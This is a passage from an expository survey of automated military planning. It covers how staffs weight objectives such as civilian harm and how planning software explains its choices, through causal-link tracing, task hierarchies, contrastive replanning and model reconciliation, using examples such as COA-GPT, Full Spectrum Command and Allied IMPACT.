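"Hard" has a weaker meaning here than in the evacuation. Aircraft losses depend partly on chance, so Bagci and colleagues capped the probability of a violation at 5%. Because the cap applies to an average, it can hide situations where violations are more frequent. For example, a plan that never breaks a limit in one situation but breaks one 10% of the time in another, equally common situation averages 5%. One of the competing methods met the cap on average but violated a limit at almost four times the allowed rate in one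 scenario.

### Who sets the weights

In the U.S. Army, the staff develops the criteria for comparing courses of action and the commander approves them, according to a winter 2016 article in *Army Chemical Review*. The article is about a common mistake in weighting these criteria. Staffs rank each course of action on each criterion, with 1 as the best rank, and the lowest total wins. Suppose course A ranks first on the important criterion and second on the minor one, and course B the reverse. Doubling the ranks on the important criterion gives A a total of 4 and B a total of 5, so A wins. But an officer might number the important criterion 1 and the minor one 2. Using those numbers as weights gives A a total of 5 and B a total of 4, so B wins. In April 2016 the Army revised *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), partly to correct errors in its instructions on weighting.

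In research prototypes, the developers usually choose the weights. Bagci and colleagues call theirs "a modeling choice" and fixed them before the experiments, so they at least could not adjust them to suit the results. The weights still have consequences that a commander might reject. In a mission with four crewed aircraft, losing one lowers the score by 0.0875, and destroying another 22% of the target value would offset that loss. The score alone would permit this trade, but a separate survival constraint rules it out.

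Three researchers at the University of New South Wales have tried to let simulation data set the weights. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, argue that a commander cannot judge every ethical trade-off in a very large number of simulated scenarios. People would approve the ethical measures beforehand and choose among the surviving options afterwards, while the computer derived the weights in between. In their worked example, an autonomous weapon faces two scenarios that score differently on force protection (the advantage of engaging) and proportionality (how permissible it is to use force):

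| | Force protection | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, scenario 1 | 15 | 4 |
| Average score, scenario 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Weights from simulation data alone | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Weights from data plus an expert's estimates | 0.07 | 0.93 |

Scenario 1 scores higher with the data-only weights (9.94 to 8.92), but scenario 2 scores higher when the expert's estimates are included (9.86 to 4.77). Akay and colleagues conclude that the process needs to include human judgement.

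That conclusion is reasonable, but the formula measures how far the expert's estimates differ from the simulation's. The 0.93 therefore does not mean that the expert considered proportionality thirteen times as important as force protection. If the expert had agreed exactly with the simulation about proportionality, its weight would have been zero. In their data-only reasoning, Akay and colleagues argue that casualties should get less weight if they are high in every scenario, because they then contribute less to the decision. This makes some sense for choosing between the scenarios, but uniformly high casualties are also a reason to choose none of them.

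Even if the commander sets the weights personally, it is doubtful that they express the commander's intent. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) quotes Australian doctrine, which defines intent as a concise expression of an operation's "purpose, method and end state". An end state translates fairly well into goals, and parts of the method into constraints. The purpose is harder to translate, because subordinates use it to decide what to do when the plan stops working. If the port closes after the aircraft have taken off, a pilot who knows that the purpose is to get civilians out of danger will look for another safe place to land. An AI planner whose goal is "civilians at the port" will find no plan, and changing the weights in the evacuation model would not help.

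### Whether one number can stand for civilian harm

The best argument for explicit weights is that leaving civilians out of the calculation amounts to giving them a weight of zero. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), which describes a U.S. Army research system that uses a language model to write courses of action, leaves them out. Its score adds 10 points for each enemy unit neutralised and each friendly unit that advances over a bridge, and subtracts 10 for each friendly unit lost or retreating. The paper's two other measures are friendly and enemy casualties. Bagci and colleagues' score has no term for civilians either.

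Weights also leave a record, so if a staff valued a clinic's power supply at 8 last month and at 3 today, a reviewer can ask what changed. Human judgement rarely leaves a record that is so easy to check. Yet according to *ATP 5-0.2-1*, a U.S. Army staff guide from December 2020, assessing the effects on the population always depends on a leader's experience and judgement, while staffs commonly use a calculator in wargames to estimate combat power and military casualties.

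However, a single $w$ covers very different harms. It would be the same whether the clinic had two patients or two hundred, and whether the power came back in an hour or a month. A modeller could add a weight for each patient and each hour, but if those weights are finite, a long enough delay or a high enough risk to the crew will still outweigh the harm to the patients.

Weighted sums can also miss reasonable compromises, a limitation that *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) notes in its review of methods for ranking objectives. Suppose one plan takes three hours and cuts off 100 households, another takes seven hours and cuts off none, and a compromise takes six hours and cuts off 40. If the sum includes only hours and households, the compromise beats the seven-hour plan only if each household cut off counts for less than 0.025 hours, and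 it beats the three-hour plan only if each counts for more than 0.05. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the planner will never choose the compromise, although a commander might prefer it.

People also change their behaviour once a number is used to measure success. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) compares the scoring in COA-GPT with the body count in Vietnam, where units exaggerated enemy casualties and played down their own to please superiors. It cites a study in which only 2% of American commanders thought the body count an effective measure. A weight on civilian harm would be open to similar abuse. A staff that wanted the radar strike could set $w$ at 5 and present the commander with a cost of 10 against 11, as if the choice followed from the calculation alone.

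The UK guidance goes further, stating that nobody can "simply code for 'reasonableness'". Its main example is the legal duty to warn civilians before an attack that may affect them. A force can give the warning and still find that many residents are too old, ill or frightened to leave. The force has followed the rule, but it owes no less protection to those who stay. The guidance therefore relies on professional discretion and recommends that AI systems present information in a way that lets people exercise it. It is intended only to start discussion among project teams, and it does not explain how an officer should decide when no value overrides the others.

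In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, Christopher Denzel (2026), a U.S. Marine Corps planner at U.S. Forces Japan, raises a related worry about language models, which he and his colleagues used in live campaign planning. The models repeatedly produced coherent accounts of the headquarters' mission, but each account failed in a different place, usually because it put one of the command's roles above the others. The planners eventually recommended that the commander accept three separate roles, each with its own priorities.

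Denzel thinks the danger is that AI makes balanced, complete-looking plans easy to produce, so a staff can brief one before anybody has decided what to sacrifice. He writes that priority "is not discovered in the data, but asserted by an authority". He wants staffs to show commanders where each AI-generated framing fails. His evidence is experience at one headquarters, and campaign planning is much vaguer than choosing between a road and a flight.

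A numerical weight is easier to find than a priority hidden in fluent prose, but Denzel also rejects weighting schemes as a substitute for the commander's choice. The evacuation example supports him, since nothing in the model shows whether $w$ should be 5 or 7. One way to keep that choice visible is to leave $w$ blank and report the break-even point. Strike and fly is better unless the clinic's power is worth more than six hours, so the commander has to judge only whether it is. This works well when one weight is in dispute. With two, the break-even point becomes the line $w = 4 + r$, and few commanders could picture the equivalent for twenty.

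## Explaining why an action is in the plan

If the clinic's power has a low weight, the planner strikes the radar and flies. The penalty totals explain why that plan beat the road plan, but they leave open what the strike is doing in it. An operator who asks "why strike the radar?" probably wants to know what the strike makes possible. Software can work that out by following causal links from one action to the next. ("Why not go by road?" needs a different method, which the next section covers.)

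### From the strike to the port

The basic procedure is short:

1. Take the action and list its postconditions.
2. For each postcondition, look for a later action that has it as a precondition, or a goal that requires it. A match counts only if nothing in between undoes the fact.
3. Repeat these steps for every later action that turns up.
4. Stop when a chain reaches a goal or no matches remain.

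One of the strike's two postconditions, "radar off", is a precondition of the flight, so a causal link runs from the strike to the flight. The flight's only postcondition, "civilians at the port", is the goal. The force therefore strikes the radar so that the aircraft can fly and get the civilians to the port.

The postcondition "clinic without power" matches nothing, so it is a side effect. The chain to the goal is complete without it, so a program that prints only the chain leaves out the clinic. Harm to bystanders will usually be among the unmatched postconditions, because plans seldom depend on it. For ethical scrutiny, the program should print these postconditions next to the chain. This takes almost no extra computation, because the search has already checked every postcondition.

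Software can also follow the links backward, from an action's preconditions to whatever made them true. For the strike, these links lead directly to the initial state.

### Actions that supply nothing

In the wasteful eight-hour plan, the civilians go by road, so neither of the strike's postconditions matches anything, and the procedure finds no chain from the strike to the goal. The operator can delete the strike without affecting the evacuation.

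A chain justifies its actions only if it reaches a goal. Suppose a drone first flies out to locate the radar. That flight meets the strike's precondition "target located", but in this plan the strike doesn't contribute to any goal, so the reconnaissance has no justification either.

An action without a chain may still have a purpose that the model leaves out. For example, the staff may want the radar off because other aircraft will pass through tomorrow. The operator should ask about such purposes before deleting an action, particularly one that protects someone. Suppose the staff add a delivery of generator fuel to the clinic before the strike. The delivery makes "generator fuelled" true, but no later action has that as a precondition. The simple procedure would therefore classify the delivery as useless, although the clinic would lose power without it.

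One safeguard is to delete each action in turn and check whether the rest of the plan still works. If "clinic has power" is a goal, the plan fails without the fuel delivery, which shows that the delivery matters. If nobody made it a goal, the plan passes the check without the delivery, and an officer simplifying the plan might remove the one step that helps the patients.

Another complication arises when two actions supply the same fact. Say the force also sends a team to sabotage the radar by hand, which turns it off without affecting the clinic. The flight needs "radar off" only once, so whichever action the software doesn't credit looks unnecessary. One simple rule credits the action that supplied the fact last, so the explanation could depend on the order in which the plan happens to list them. An operator who heard only "we strike the radar so that the aircraft can fly" might approve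 a strike that cuts off the clinic, even though the plan would work without it. The software should therefore list every action that supplies a fact.

A second action that supplies the same condition can be useful as a backup. If the strike and the sabotage each have an independent 80% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 96%. In a STRIPS model every action succeeds, so a backup does not improve the plan's chance of success.

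### Explanations as proofs

At Ulm University in Germany, Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues (2012), in *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*, turned this kind of tracing into formal logic. Write $\mathrm{CR}(s, p, s')$ when step $s$ supplies fact $p$ to step $s'$, and $\mathrm{Nec}(s)$ when step $s$ is necessary. Their first two rules are:

$$\mathrm{CR}(s, g, \mathrm{goal}) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Nec}(s)$$

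$$\mathrm{CR}(s, p, s') \wedge \mathrm{Nec}(s') \Rightarrow \mathrm{Nec}(s)$$

Under the two rules, a step is necessary if it supplies a goal or something another necessary step needs. In the evacuation, the flight is necessary because it supplies the goal, and the strike is necessary because it supplies "radar off" to the flight. These two statements explain why the strike is in the plan and prove that it is necessary under these rules. If the planner works correctly, every explanation built this way is also correct, but only with respect to the planning model.

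Seegebarth and colleagues call a step necessary if the plan at hand would stop working without it, and they point out that a different plan may not contain the step. The road plan, for example, gets the civilians to the port without any strike. Even the claim about the plan at hand can be false when two actions supply the same fact, because the rules still imply that whichever action the plan's links record as the source is necessary. "Used for" would be a better label than "necessary" in an interface for commanders.

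The same logic can explain the order of two steps. Often the earlier step supplies something to the later one, but sometimes the reason is that one step would ruin the other. Suppose the plan includes finishing a surgery at the clinic. The surgery needs electricity, which the strike would cut, so the surgery has to come first even though neither step supplies anything to the other. Planners call such a conflict a threat and resolve it by moving one of the steps. An operator who wanted to bring the strike forward would need to know this reason.

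Many planners that search forward from the initial state do not record causal links. Software can work out the links afterwards from the finished plan and the preconditions and postconditions of its actions, so this kind of explanation doesn't require a special planner.

### Explaining an action by the task it belongs to

Armies also explain actions by the larger task they are part of. A soldier guards a street because the squad is securing a building, and the squad secures the building because the platoon has orders to clear it. Hierarchical planners work in a similar way. They start with abstract tasks and use recipes, called methods, to replace each one with smaller tasks until only executable actions remain. For the evacuation, the result might be:

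```
evacuate the town
    suppress air defences
        strike radar
    airlift civilians
        fly
```

The radar strike is in the plan because it is part of suppressing air defences, which is part of the evacuation the commander ordered. Under two rules from Seegebarth and colleagues, a task is necessary if it was in the original assignment or if it comes from breaking down another necessary task.

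Their hybrid planner combines hierarchies with causal links, so a proof can switch between the two. In their example, a phone user asks why a plan for sending a photo begins with opening the album. Opening the album lets the user select a picture, which then lets them press "send by e-mail". Pressing that button is part of the task "send picture", which was in the original assignment.

Hierarchies shorten explanations of long plans. An abstract task inherits the links between its actions and the rest of the plan, so the software can report, without mentioning individual missiles, that suppressing the air defences makes the airlift possible. But the clinic's loss of power isn't linked to any other part of the plan, so the abstract task doesn't inherit it, and a senior officer who reads only the top level would see no mention of the clinic.

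Even in a modest plan, a single step can have many explanations. Seegebarth and colleagues tested their prototype on a plan with 26 executable steps and the 21 abstract ones behind them, allowing two seconds per step. It found an average of 961 explanations per step. Six steps had only one, while another had at least 8,147 when the time ran out. The number grows quickly because chains branch. If each step has two links onward, a step ten links from the goal has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ chains to the goal.

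An action can be in a plan for more than one reason, so somebody has to decide which reason to show. Suppose the strike on the radar both protects the evacuation flight and clears the way for a bombing raid in the same plan. "So that the civilians can leave" and "so that the bombers can get through" are both correct explanations, but an operator who sees only the first gets a misleading picture of the plan. Seegebarth and colleagues suggest choosing by the length of the explanation and by what the user already knows, but they left the question of what makes a good explanation to future user studies. They also suggest skipping steps that a user can fill in, and acknowledge that the result would no longer be a strict proof.

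A later program, Ulm University's *PANDA Explanation*, translates the proofs into English or German and answers questions such as "Why do I have to execute this action at all?" *Plan Verbalisation for Robots Acting in Dynamic Environments*, by Gavriilidis, Carreno and colleagues, presents software that gives a more basic narration of an underwater vehicle's plan, with sentences such as "auv has started moving from wp0 to wp10". This helps people who cannot read PDDL, but the sentence doesn't give the purpose of the movement.

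All these chains end at a goal or an assigned task, which Seegebarth and colleagues call the "most fundamental, unquestionable raison d'être for any plan". That is reasonable in a logical system, which has to take something as given. But a commander may well question whether the mission was worth assigning, and a chain of this kind cannot help answer that question.

### Questioning simulated soldiers

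Some of the early work on explaining automated behaviour came from military training. After a live exercise, soldiers hold an after-action review, where the people who played the enemy can describe what they did and why. When software plays the enemy, the trainees have nobody who can explain its actions to them.

*Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Core, Lane and colleagues, 2006) describes two early attempts to fill this gap. One was Debrief, a 1994 program for simulated pilots. To find out what had caused a decision, it reran the pilot's reasoning with parts of the situation changed. The other was Full Spectrum Command, whose developers, according to Core and colleagues, coined the term "explainable artificial intelligence".

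Full Spectrum Command was a training game for the U.S. Army in which the user commanded a light infantry company of about 120 simulated soldiers. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) describes how the software broke down the task the user gave each platoon. The software split "clear building" into "secure building perimeter" and "assault building". It then divided the assault into one task per floor, then one per room, and finally a position for each soldier.

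Afterwards the user could replay the mission, click on a friendly soldier and choose from five questions about the platoon:

- What is its mission?
- What is the status of that mission?
- How is it organised?
- How many soldiers does it have?
- How much ammunition is left?

A typical answer was that 2nd platoon's mission was to clear a building, which consisted of securing the perimeter and then assaulting. The menu had no "why" question, and Van Lent and colleagues admit that the system could not explain why the perimeter has to be secure before the assault. The recipe specified the order of the two tasks but not what securing the perimeter was meant to do for the assault. The tasks' preconditions and goal conditions only controlled when each task started and finished.

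An explanation that relies on the hierarchy alone can show that an action belongs to the standard procedure, but the procedure may be mistaken or unsuited to the case.

Early versions of the game also explained the behaviour of squads and fire teams. The developers removed those answers, partly to keep trainees focused on their platoons and partly because the explanations revealed behaviour that departed from Army doctrine. According to van Lent and colleagues, people watching the soldiers move could not see these departures. The explanations exposed faults that observation missed, which is the best reason for having them. Removing them did little harm in a training game, but a contractor selling a system for real operations would also be tempted to remove explanations that exposed its faults.

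Instructors at Fort Benning used the game in a course for infantry captains, and U.S. soldiers used it to train Afghan officers. In a 2003 Army evaluation, 60% of the soldiers thought it had high training value, but the results did not cover the game's explanations, so they don't show whether the explanations helped.

### Why did you throw the grenade?

The same research group at the University of Southern California then connected its explanation software to OneSAF, another Army simulation. *Design Recommendations to Support Automated Explanation and Tutoring* (Gomboc, Solomon and colleagues) gives the example of a fire team clearing a room. The team lines up outside, one soldier throws in a grenade, and the others enter. The software could not answer "Why did you throw a grenade into the room?" because OneSAF did not represent the purpose of the throw.

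The purpose of the throw was to suppress enemy fire. If "enemy fire suppressed" had been a postcondition of the throw and a precondition for entering the room, the procedure for tracing links would have found this answer at once. It could also have supported a question about what else the team could have done to suppress enemy fire, which Gomboc and colleagues wanted to allow and which matters a great deal if there may be a family in the room.

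Gomboc and colleagues list 18 questions on topics such as health, location, tasks and weapons, and show which ones their system could answer for OneSAF and for Full Spectrum Command. None is a "why" question because, they say, the simulators did not expose the reasoning behind behaviour. In OneSAF, the behaviour model omitted the goals of the person running the simulation, preconditions were incomplete, and the basic actions were written in ordinary program code that the explanation software could not interpret. Core and colleagues made the same point in 2006, noting that a procedure that always throws the grenade before entering contains no reason for throwing it. The group was using an early version of OneSAF, and later versions recorded some of the missing details.

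Shooting was especially hard to explain. A separate piece of code fired a soldier's weapon whenever the soldier saw an enemy and had ammunition, and the rules of engagement allowed it. These shots did not necessarily follow from any task in the plan, and the code did not record why it fired.

Core and colleagues give the example of a simulated rifleman who, because of a programming error, fires without checking the rules of engagement. Someone watching the simulation would notice the error only when he fired in a situation where the rules forbade it, which might take many runs. Asking about a single lawful shot would reveal that the check was missing from his reasoning. This is one of the better arguments for asking about actions that turned out well, since a faulty decision can still produce a correct result.

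If a simulator lacks the necessary information, people can add it. Core and colleagues describe three options:

| What the simulator contains | How to get the explanations | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Goals, preconditions and effects | import them automatically | few simulators are built this way |
| Rules that mix them with other conditions | label them by hand, then import them | labels can fall behind the rules |
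| Ordinary program code | write a separate description by hand | every change has to be made twice |

In the last case, the explanation comes from a different source than the behaviour. If a programmer changes how a soldier clears a room but nobody updates the description, the software will fluently describe something the soldier no longer does.

In the group's next project, a negotiation trainer, a U.S. Army captain has to persuade a doctor to move his clinic away from a planned attack. Afterwards the trainee can ask the simulated doctor what running the clinic requires, and the answer includes supplies, safe patients and neutrality. The trainee can then ask which actions might change the doctor's neutrality, and learns that one is having American troops move the clinic. Local people or the doctor himself could move it instead. The software can give these answers because its designers explicitly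 modeled neutrality as a precondition of running a clinic.

Van Lent and colleagues had proposed a more ambitious remedy: a system could store the basic principles of a domain, rather than recipes, and plan from them. Its behaviour and explanations would match because both would come from those principles. Gomboc and colleagues concluded that developers should design for explanation early, because adding it later requires extensive revision.

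### Plans as lists of constraints

Austin Tate, a planning researcher at the University of Edinburgh, wanted people to be able to read a plan while it was still being developed. In *Intelligible AI Planning*, he argues that black-box planners are unacceptable in many situations because people and software need to build plans together. His group had developed O-Plan, a hierarchical planner, and was designing a lighter successor, I-Plan, with funding from DARPA, the U.S. Air Force Research Laboratory and the British defence research agency.

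Tate treats a plan as a set of constraints on what may happen. For the evacuation, the constraints might look like this:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Issue still to settle | how will the clinic get power? |
| Activity to include | strike radar, fly |
| Order | strike before flying |
| Choice of object | which aircraft |
| Authority | who may approve the strike |
| Resources | fuel for the flight |

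The first row is the most unusual because Tate makes unresolved issues a formal part of the plan, while a STRIPS plan is a finished sequence with no place for them. Tate's software repeatedly picks an issue, changes the plan to deal with it, and checks that the plan still respects the other constraints. An officer could add the clinic as an issue before anyone had decided what to do about it, and it would stay on the list until somebody dealt with it. Authority also has its own category, whereas in PDDL "target authorised" is a precondition like any other.

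Tate's case rests partly on the psychologist Gary Klein's studies of experts under stress, who appear to solve problems in ways that resemble hierarchical planning. If so, officers should find such plans easier to follow than the output of a purely mathematical solver. Tate would still allow powerful solvers for parts of the problem, as long as the overall plan stayed readable. The argument is plausible, but a commander might understand each line in a list of several hundred constraints and still not understand the plan as a whole. Tate presents I-Plan as a design and reports no trial of whether people understood its plans better.

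### Allied IMPACT

A 2018 trial combined several kinds of explanation in one military system, Allied IMPACT, which Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States had jointly built to let one person manage many uncrewed vehicles. During the exercise Autonomous Warrior, a single operator managed 17 vehicles. Each would usually need a team of about four, or about 68 people in total.

Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022), in *Case Study*, examined the system for the Australian defence department. The operator "called a play", as in American football, by choosing a task such as searching an area. The software then proposed a vehicle and a plan. Several features helped the operator to question the proposal or keep track of events:

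| Feature | What the operator could find out |
|---|---|
| Asset ratings | why the software chose this vehicle, and how it rated the others |
| Policy checks | whether the plan broke a policy in the system |
| Weapons module | which steps remained before an attack, and why a step had failed |
| Provenance records | where data came from, and who or what had changed it |
| Narrative | briefings, notifications and answers to questions |

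The weapons module, called the Authority Pathway, took the operator through nine steps based on the law of armed conflict. At least one step, authorising engagement of the target, required approval from command. In planning terms, the module handled permissions. It kept the decision behind a permission visible instead of reducing it to a yes or no.

These features are useful, but they give different information from a causal chain. A rating shows why one drone was a better choice than another for a search, but the purpose of the search comes from the operator who called the play. A policy check shows that a plan complies with the policies in the system, which in the trial covered only conflicts between aircraft, airspace use and communications relay. Gaetjens and colleagues ask how an operator would know that an applicable policy had not been entered. A plan could pass every check in the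 trial version without the software taking any account of civilians.

The operators also reported faults. When several attacks were in progress, it was sometimes unclear which one the weapons module was referring to. The module once failed to update during an engagement, and the narrative once gave details of an attack that the module did not appear to have approved. Gaetjens and colleagues warn that a mistake in this module could leave an operator liable for war crimes.

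The most instructive of these faults is the contradiction between two parts of one system about whether an attack had approval. An operator looking at only one part would have had no reason to doubt it. The partner countries had built the modules separately and joined them in a short time, so it would have been hard to follow Van Lent and colleagues' advice to generate behaviour and explanation from one source. Most large military systems also come from several suppliers.

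Allied IMPACT was a research system not intended for deployment, and its developers would presumably have fixed many of these problems in a later version. Getting an explanation to a busy person is likely to remain difficult for longer. Operators sometimes missed critical information because no alert pointed it out, but more alerts could distract them from other tasks. They also had no way to acknowledge a message, so anyone using the logs to establish accountability would have struggled to tell whether an operator had ignored a warning or never seen it.

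## Explaining why an alternative was not chosen

The causal chain from the radar strike to the port is correct, but the road plan has an equally good one, in which clearing the road lets the civilians drive there. Neither chain refers to the other plan, so an operator who asks "why not drive?" learns nothing about the road from an explanation of what the strike is for.

"Why not drive?" is a contrastive question, which has the form "why A rather than B?". Researchers call B, the alternative the questioner had in mind, the foil. People often leave it unspoken. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) repeats a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When asked why he robbed banks, he replied that that was where the money was. His answer explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anything. "Why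 strike the radar?" is just as ambiguous. If the operator means "rather than flying with the radar on", the flight's precondition is a sufficient answer. If the operator means "rather than going by road", the software has to compare two plans.

Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people animations of three planning problems: a family crossing a river, a parcel delivery and a robot arranging objects. The participants wrote down 168 questions, 157 of which began with "why". Krarup and colleagues count about 90% of the questions as contrastive, but this is generous, because they treat the largest group, 75 questions about why an action was in the plan, as contrasts with leaving the action out. Only 52 questions were about a missing action that the participant had expected to see. The study shows fairly clearly that people ask about particular decisions more than about how the planner works. It is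 weaker evidence that they usually have a definite alternative in mind.

### Turning the question into a second plan

Krarup and colleagues answer a contrastive question by producing a plan that contains the foil:

1. The operator picks a question about the plan, such as "why is driving not in the plan?"
2. The software turns the foil into a constraint: the plan must include driving.
3. It adds the constraint to a copy of the planning model.
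4. The original planner solves the new problem.
5. The software checks the second plan against the original model and shows both plans side by side, with the differences in colour.
6. The operator accepts one of the plans or asks another question.

The constraint is ordinary PDDL, so the planner itself needs no changes. To force driving into the plan, the software adds a marker to the action's effects and requires that marker in the goal. Leaving out the duration, this would look roughly as follows:

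```
(:action drive
   :precondition (open road)
   :effect (and (at civilians port) (has-driven)))

(:goal (and (at civilians port) (has-driven)))
```

Only driving can make `has-driven` true, so every valid plan now includes driving. To forbid an action, the software adds a marker that is true at the start, makes the action delete it, and requires the marker to be true at the end.

The method covers seven types of question, which account for 151 of the 168 that participants asked:

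| Type of question | Times asked | In the evacuation |
|---|---|---|
| Why is this action in the plan? | 75 | Why strike the radar? |
| Why this action here, rather than that one? | 35 | Why start with the strike, rather than with clearing the road? |
| Why is this action not in the plan? | 17 | Why not drive? |
| Why this order? | 10 | Why strike before flying? |
| Why outside this period, rather than only within it? | 6 | Why fly in daylight, rather than only at night? |
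| Why not at least this much earlier or later? | 6 | Why not strike two hours later? |
| Why not during this period? | 2 | Why is there no flight between hours four and six? |

Operators can also build up constraints over several questions. For example, PDDL2.1 has no direct way to ask why something takes so long, but an operator can move two actions closer together with each question and see how the rest of the plan changes.

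A plan can satisfy the constraint without properly answering the question. In Krarup and colleagues' warehouse example, a user asks why a robot does not set up a particular shelf, and the planner returns a plan in which the robot sets up the shelf but nobody uses it. Similarly, if an operator asked "why not clear the road?", a planner that stopped at the first plan it found might return a plan to strike the radar, fly the civilians out and clear the road for no reason. That plan takes all eight hours, so the operator might conclude that clearing the road is a terrible idea, even though the sensible plan would be to clear the road and drive. Krarup and colleagues partly address this with a stricter constraint that requires the suggested action to contribute to a goal through a causal chain.

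### Why not drive?

Suppose the limit is eight hours and losing the clinic's power carries a penalty of 4. The planner chooses to strike and fly. When the software forces it to include driving, it returns the road plan:

| | Strike and fly | Clear and drive |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 3 | 7 |
| Crew risk | 1 | 2 |
| Clinic has power at the end | no | yes |
| Total penalty | 9 | 11 |

The answer to "why not drive?" is that driving would work but scores two points worse. With a six-hour limit, the answer is that no valid plan includes driving.

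With eight hours available, a commander can order the road plan and only has to decide that the clinic's electricity is worth four more hours and more risk to the crews. With six hours, the road plan takes too long, however much the commander values the clinic. The commander has to get the deadline extended, find a second bulldozer, arrange a generator for the clinic before the strike, or choose between the strike and no evacuation. An officer who later reports that there was no other way would be right about the six-hour case, provided the model was accurate, and wrong about the eight-hour case. An interface that answered "driving is not the best option" in both cases would hide this difference.

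A difference in cost is also a weak defence of the plan, because it only reflects the priorities that somebody entered. In a trial of Krarup and colleagues' software, one participant wanted "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else". The planning model contains no such argument, because it records only the weight given to each priority, not the reasons for it.

The separate rows are therefore more useful to a commander than the total, but somebody has to choose which rows to include. Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues (2025), in *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans*, describe software that compares two robot plans by cost, expected duration and number of tasks, and describes the differences in words. By these measures, the strike does better on cost and duration and ties on the number of tasks, while the clinic appears only as part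 of the cost. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues mention the risk of injuring people as a measure users could add, and leave users to decide what makes one plan better.

### Speed and plan quality

Krarup and colleagues tested how much the constraints slow a planner down, since users are unlikely to ask a second question if the first answer takes hours. They generated ten random questions of each type for each of 12 benchmark problems about space-station crews, lifts and warehouses, 840 questions in all. The median extra time to find a first plan was under four seconds on every problem.

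The planner failed to answer 86 of the 840 questions within its limit of three minutes, or six for the slowest problem. It failed most often on questions that removed an action, leaving 30 of 120 unanswered. This matters for military use because "why strike the radar?" is a question of that type, and some actions are hard to replace. Krarup and colleagues had already discarded questions that were provably impossible to satisfy, but they could not tell whether the 86 unanswered questions had an answer.

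On the harder problems, many of the random constraints led to a better plan than the original. In one case the new plan was about a third shorter. Adding a constraint should never improve on the best plan, so those original plans cannot have been the best available. Planners often settle for a good plan because finding the best one takes too long. An operator's suspicion that there is a better way is therefore worth testing, even without a specific reason. But the second plan may also be a poor version of the operator's idea. If the planner found only a road plan that took twelve hours, the operator might wrongly give up on the road.

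Krarup and colleagues also asked 20 volunteers to question the warehouse plan. All of them saw the two plans, but only half had the differences and costs highlighted. Asked whether the explanations were satisfying, the group with highlighting gave a median answer of "somewhat agree", and the other group's median was "neutral". The trial measured satisfaction, so it does not show whether anyone understood the plan better or made a better decision. Since both groups got the second plan, the trial also gives little evidence about the value of providing a second plan.

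### Fuel, speed and other continuous quantities

In the evacuation, a planner can establish that no road plan fits into six hours by checking every possibility. Real operations, however, involve quantities that change continuously, such as a convoy's fuel or the charge in a clinic's batteries. Models that combine such quantities with discrete actions are called hybrid systems. Sarwar's doctoral thesis, *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2025), applies the method of constraining and replanning to these models, but notes that planning for them is undecidable in general, which means that no program can settle every case. When a planner returns no plan, the alternative may be impossible, or the planner may have failed to find it.

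Sarwar's remedy is to calculate which situations the system could reach within a bounded number of steps. If none of them satisfies the goal, then no plan within that bound exists, although a longer one might. An interface for commanders should keep the possible results apart:

| Result of asking "why not B?" | What the commander learns | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| A plan with B that scores worse | B works but ranks lower | decide whether the ranking is right |
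| A proof that no plan with B exists | B is impossible in this model, perhaps only up to some length of plan | change the limits or the situation, or check the model |
| The planner ran out of time | nothing about whether B is possible | allow more time or try another planner |

The last result is the most dangerous if the screen just displays "no alternative found", because a hurried reader will probably take this to mean that no alternative exists.

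Sarwar's software can also look for the best plan that contains the foil. It changes a limit and replans, halving the range each time. Applied to the evacuation deadline, this search would find that the road plan fits into eight hours but not six, then seven but not six and a half, and would soon show that the road plan needs seven hours. "You need one more hour" is a much better answer than "no plan", because the commander can ask for another hour.

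Another option is to show why the foil is impossible. Sarwar uses irreducible infeasible sets, groups of conditions that cannot all hold together but that would be compatible if any one of them were dropped. For the six-hour evacuation, one such set is:

- clearing the road takes five hours
- the drive takes two hours
- the drive cannot start until the road is clear
- the civilians must arrive within six hours

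Each line is something an officer can challenge. Perhaps the convoy could start along the part of the road that is already clear.

Software can also look for a milestone that the plan would have to pass but cannot reach. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) does this for classical planning problems when a user has suggested an impossible alternative. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) does something similar for hybrid systems. Its example is a rover that has to go through a particular doorway whichever route it takes. In the evacuation, the road would have to be open by hour four, but the bulldozer cannot finish before hour five.

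### When the operator and the planner disagree about the facts

An operator might ask "why not drive?" because they think the road is open. Comparing penalties would not correct that misunderstanding. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) argued that explanations should directly address differences between the person's beliefs and the planning model. The software compares the planning model with a model of what the person believes, and looks for corrections to those beliefs that would make the plan look right.

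Their example is a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Somebody who does not know this will wonder why the plan includes tucking in the arm. The explanation corrects only one point, by telling them that moving requires a tucked arm. They may also not know that moving requires a lowered torso, but they do not need to know it to accept the plan.

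More exactly, let $\pi^*$ be the planner's best plan and $\widehat{M}$ the person's model after the corrections. The explanation is complete when

$$C(\pi^*, \widehat{M}) = C^*_{\widehat{M}}$$

The left side is the plan's cost in the corrected model, and the right side is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. The software searches for the smallest set of corrections that makes the two equal. When Chakraborti and colleagues introduced ten differences between the models in two benchmark domains, one to three corrections were enough. But on one problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

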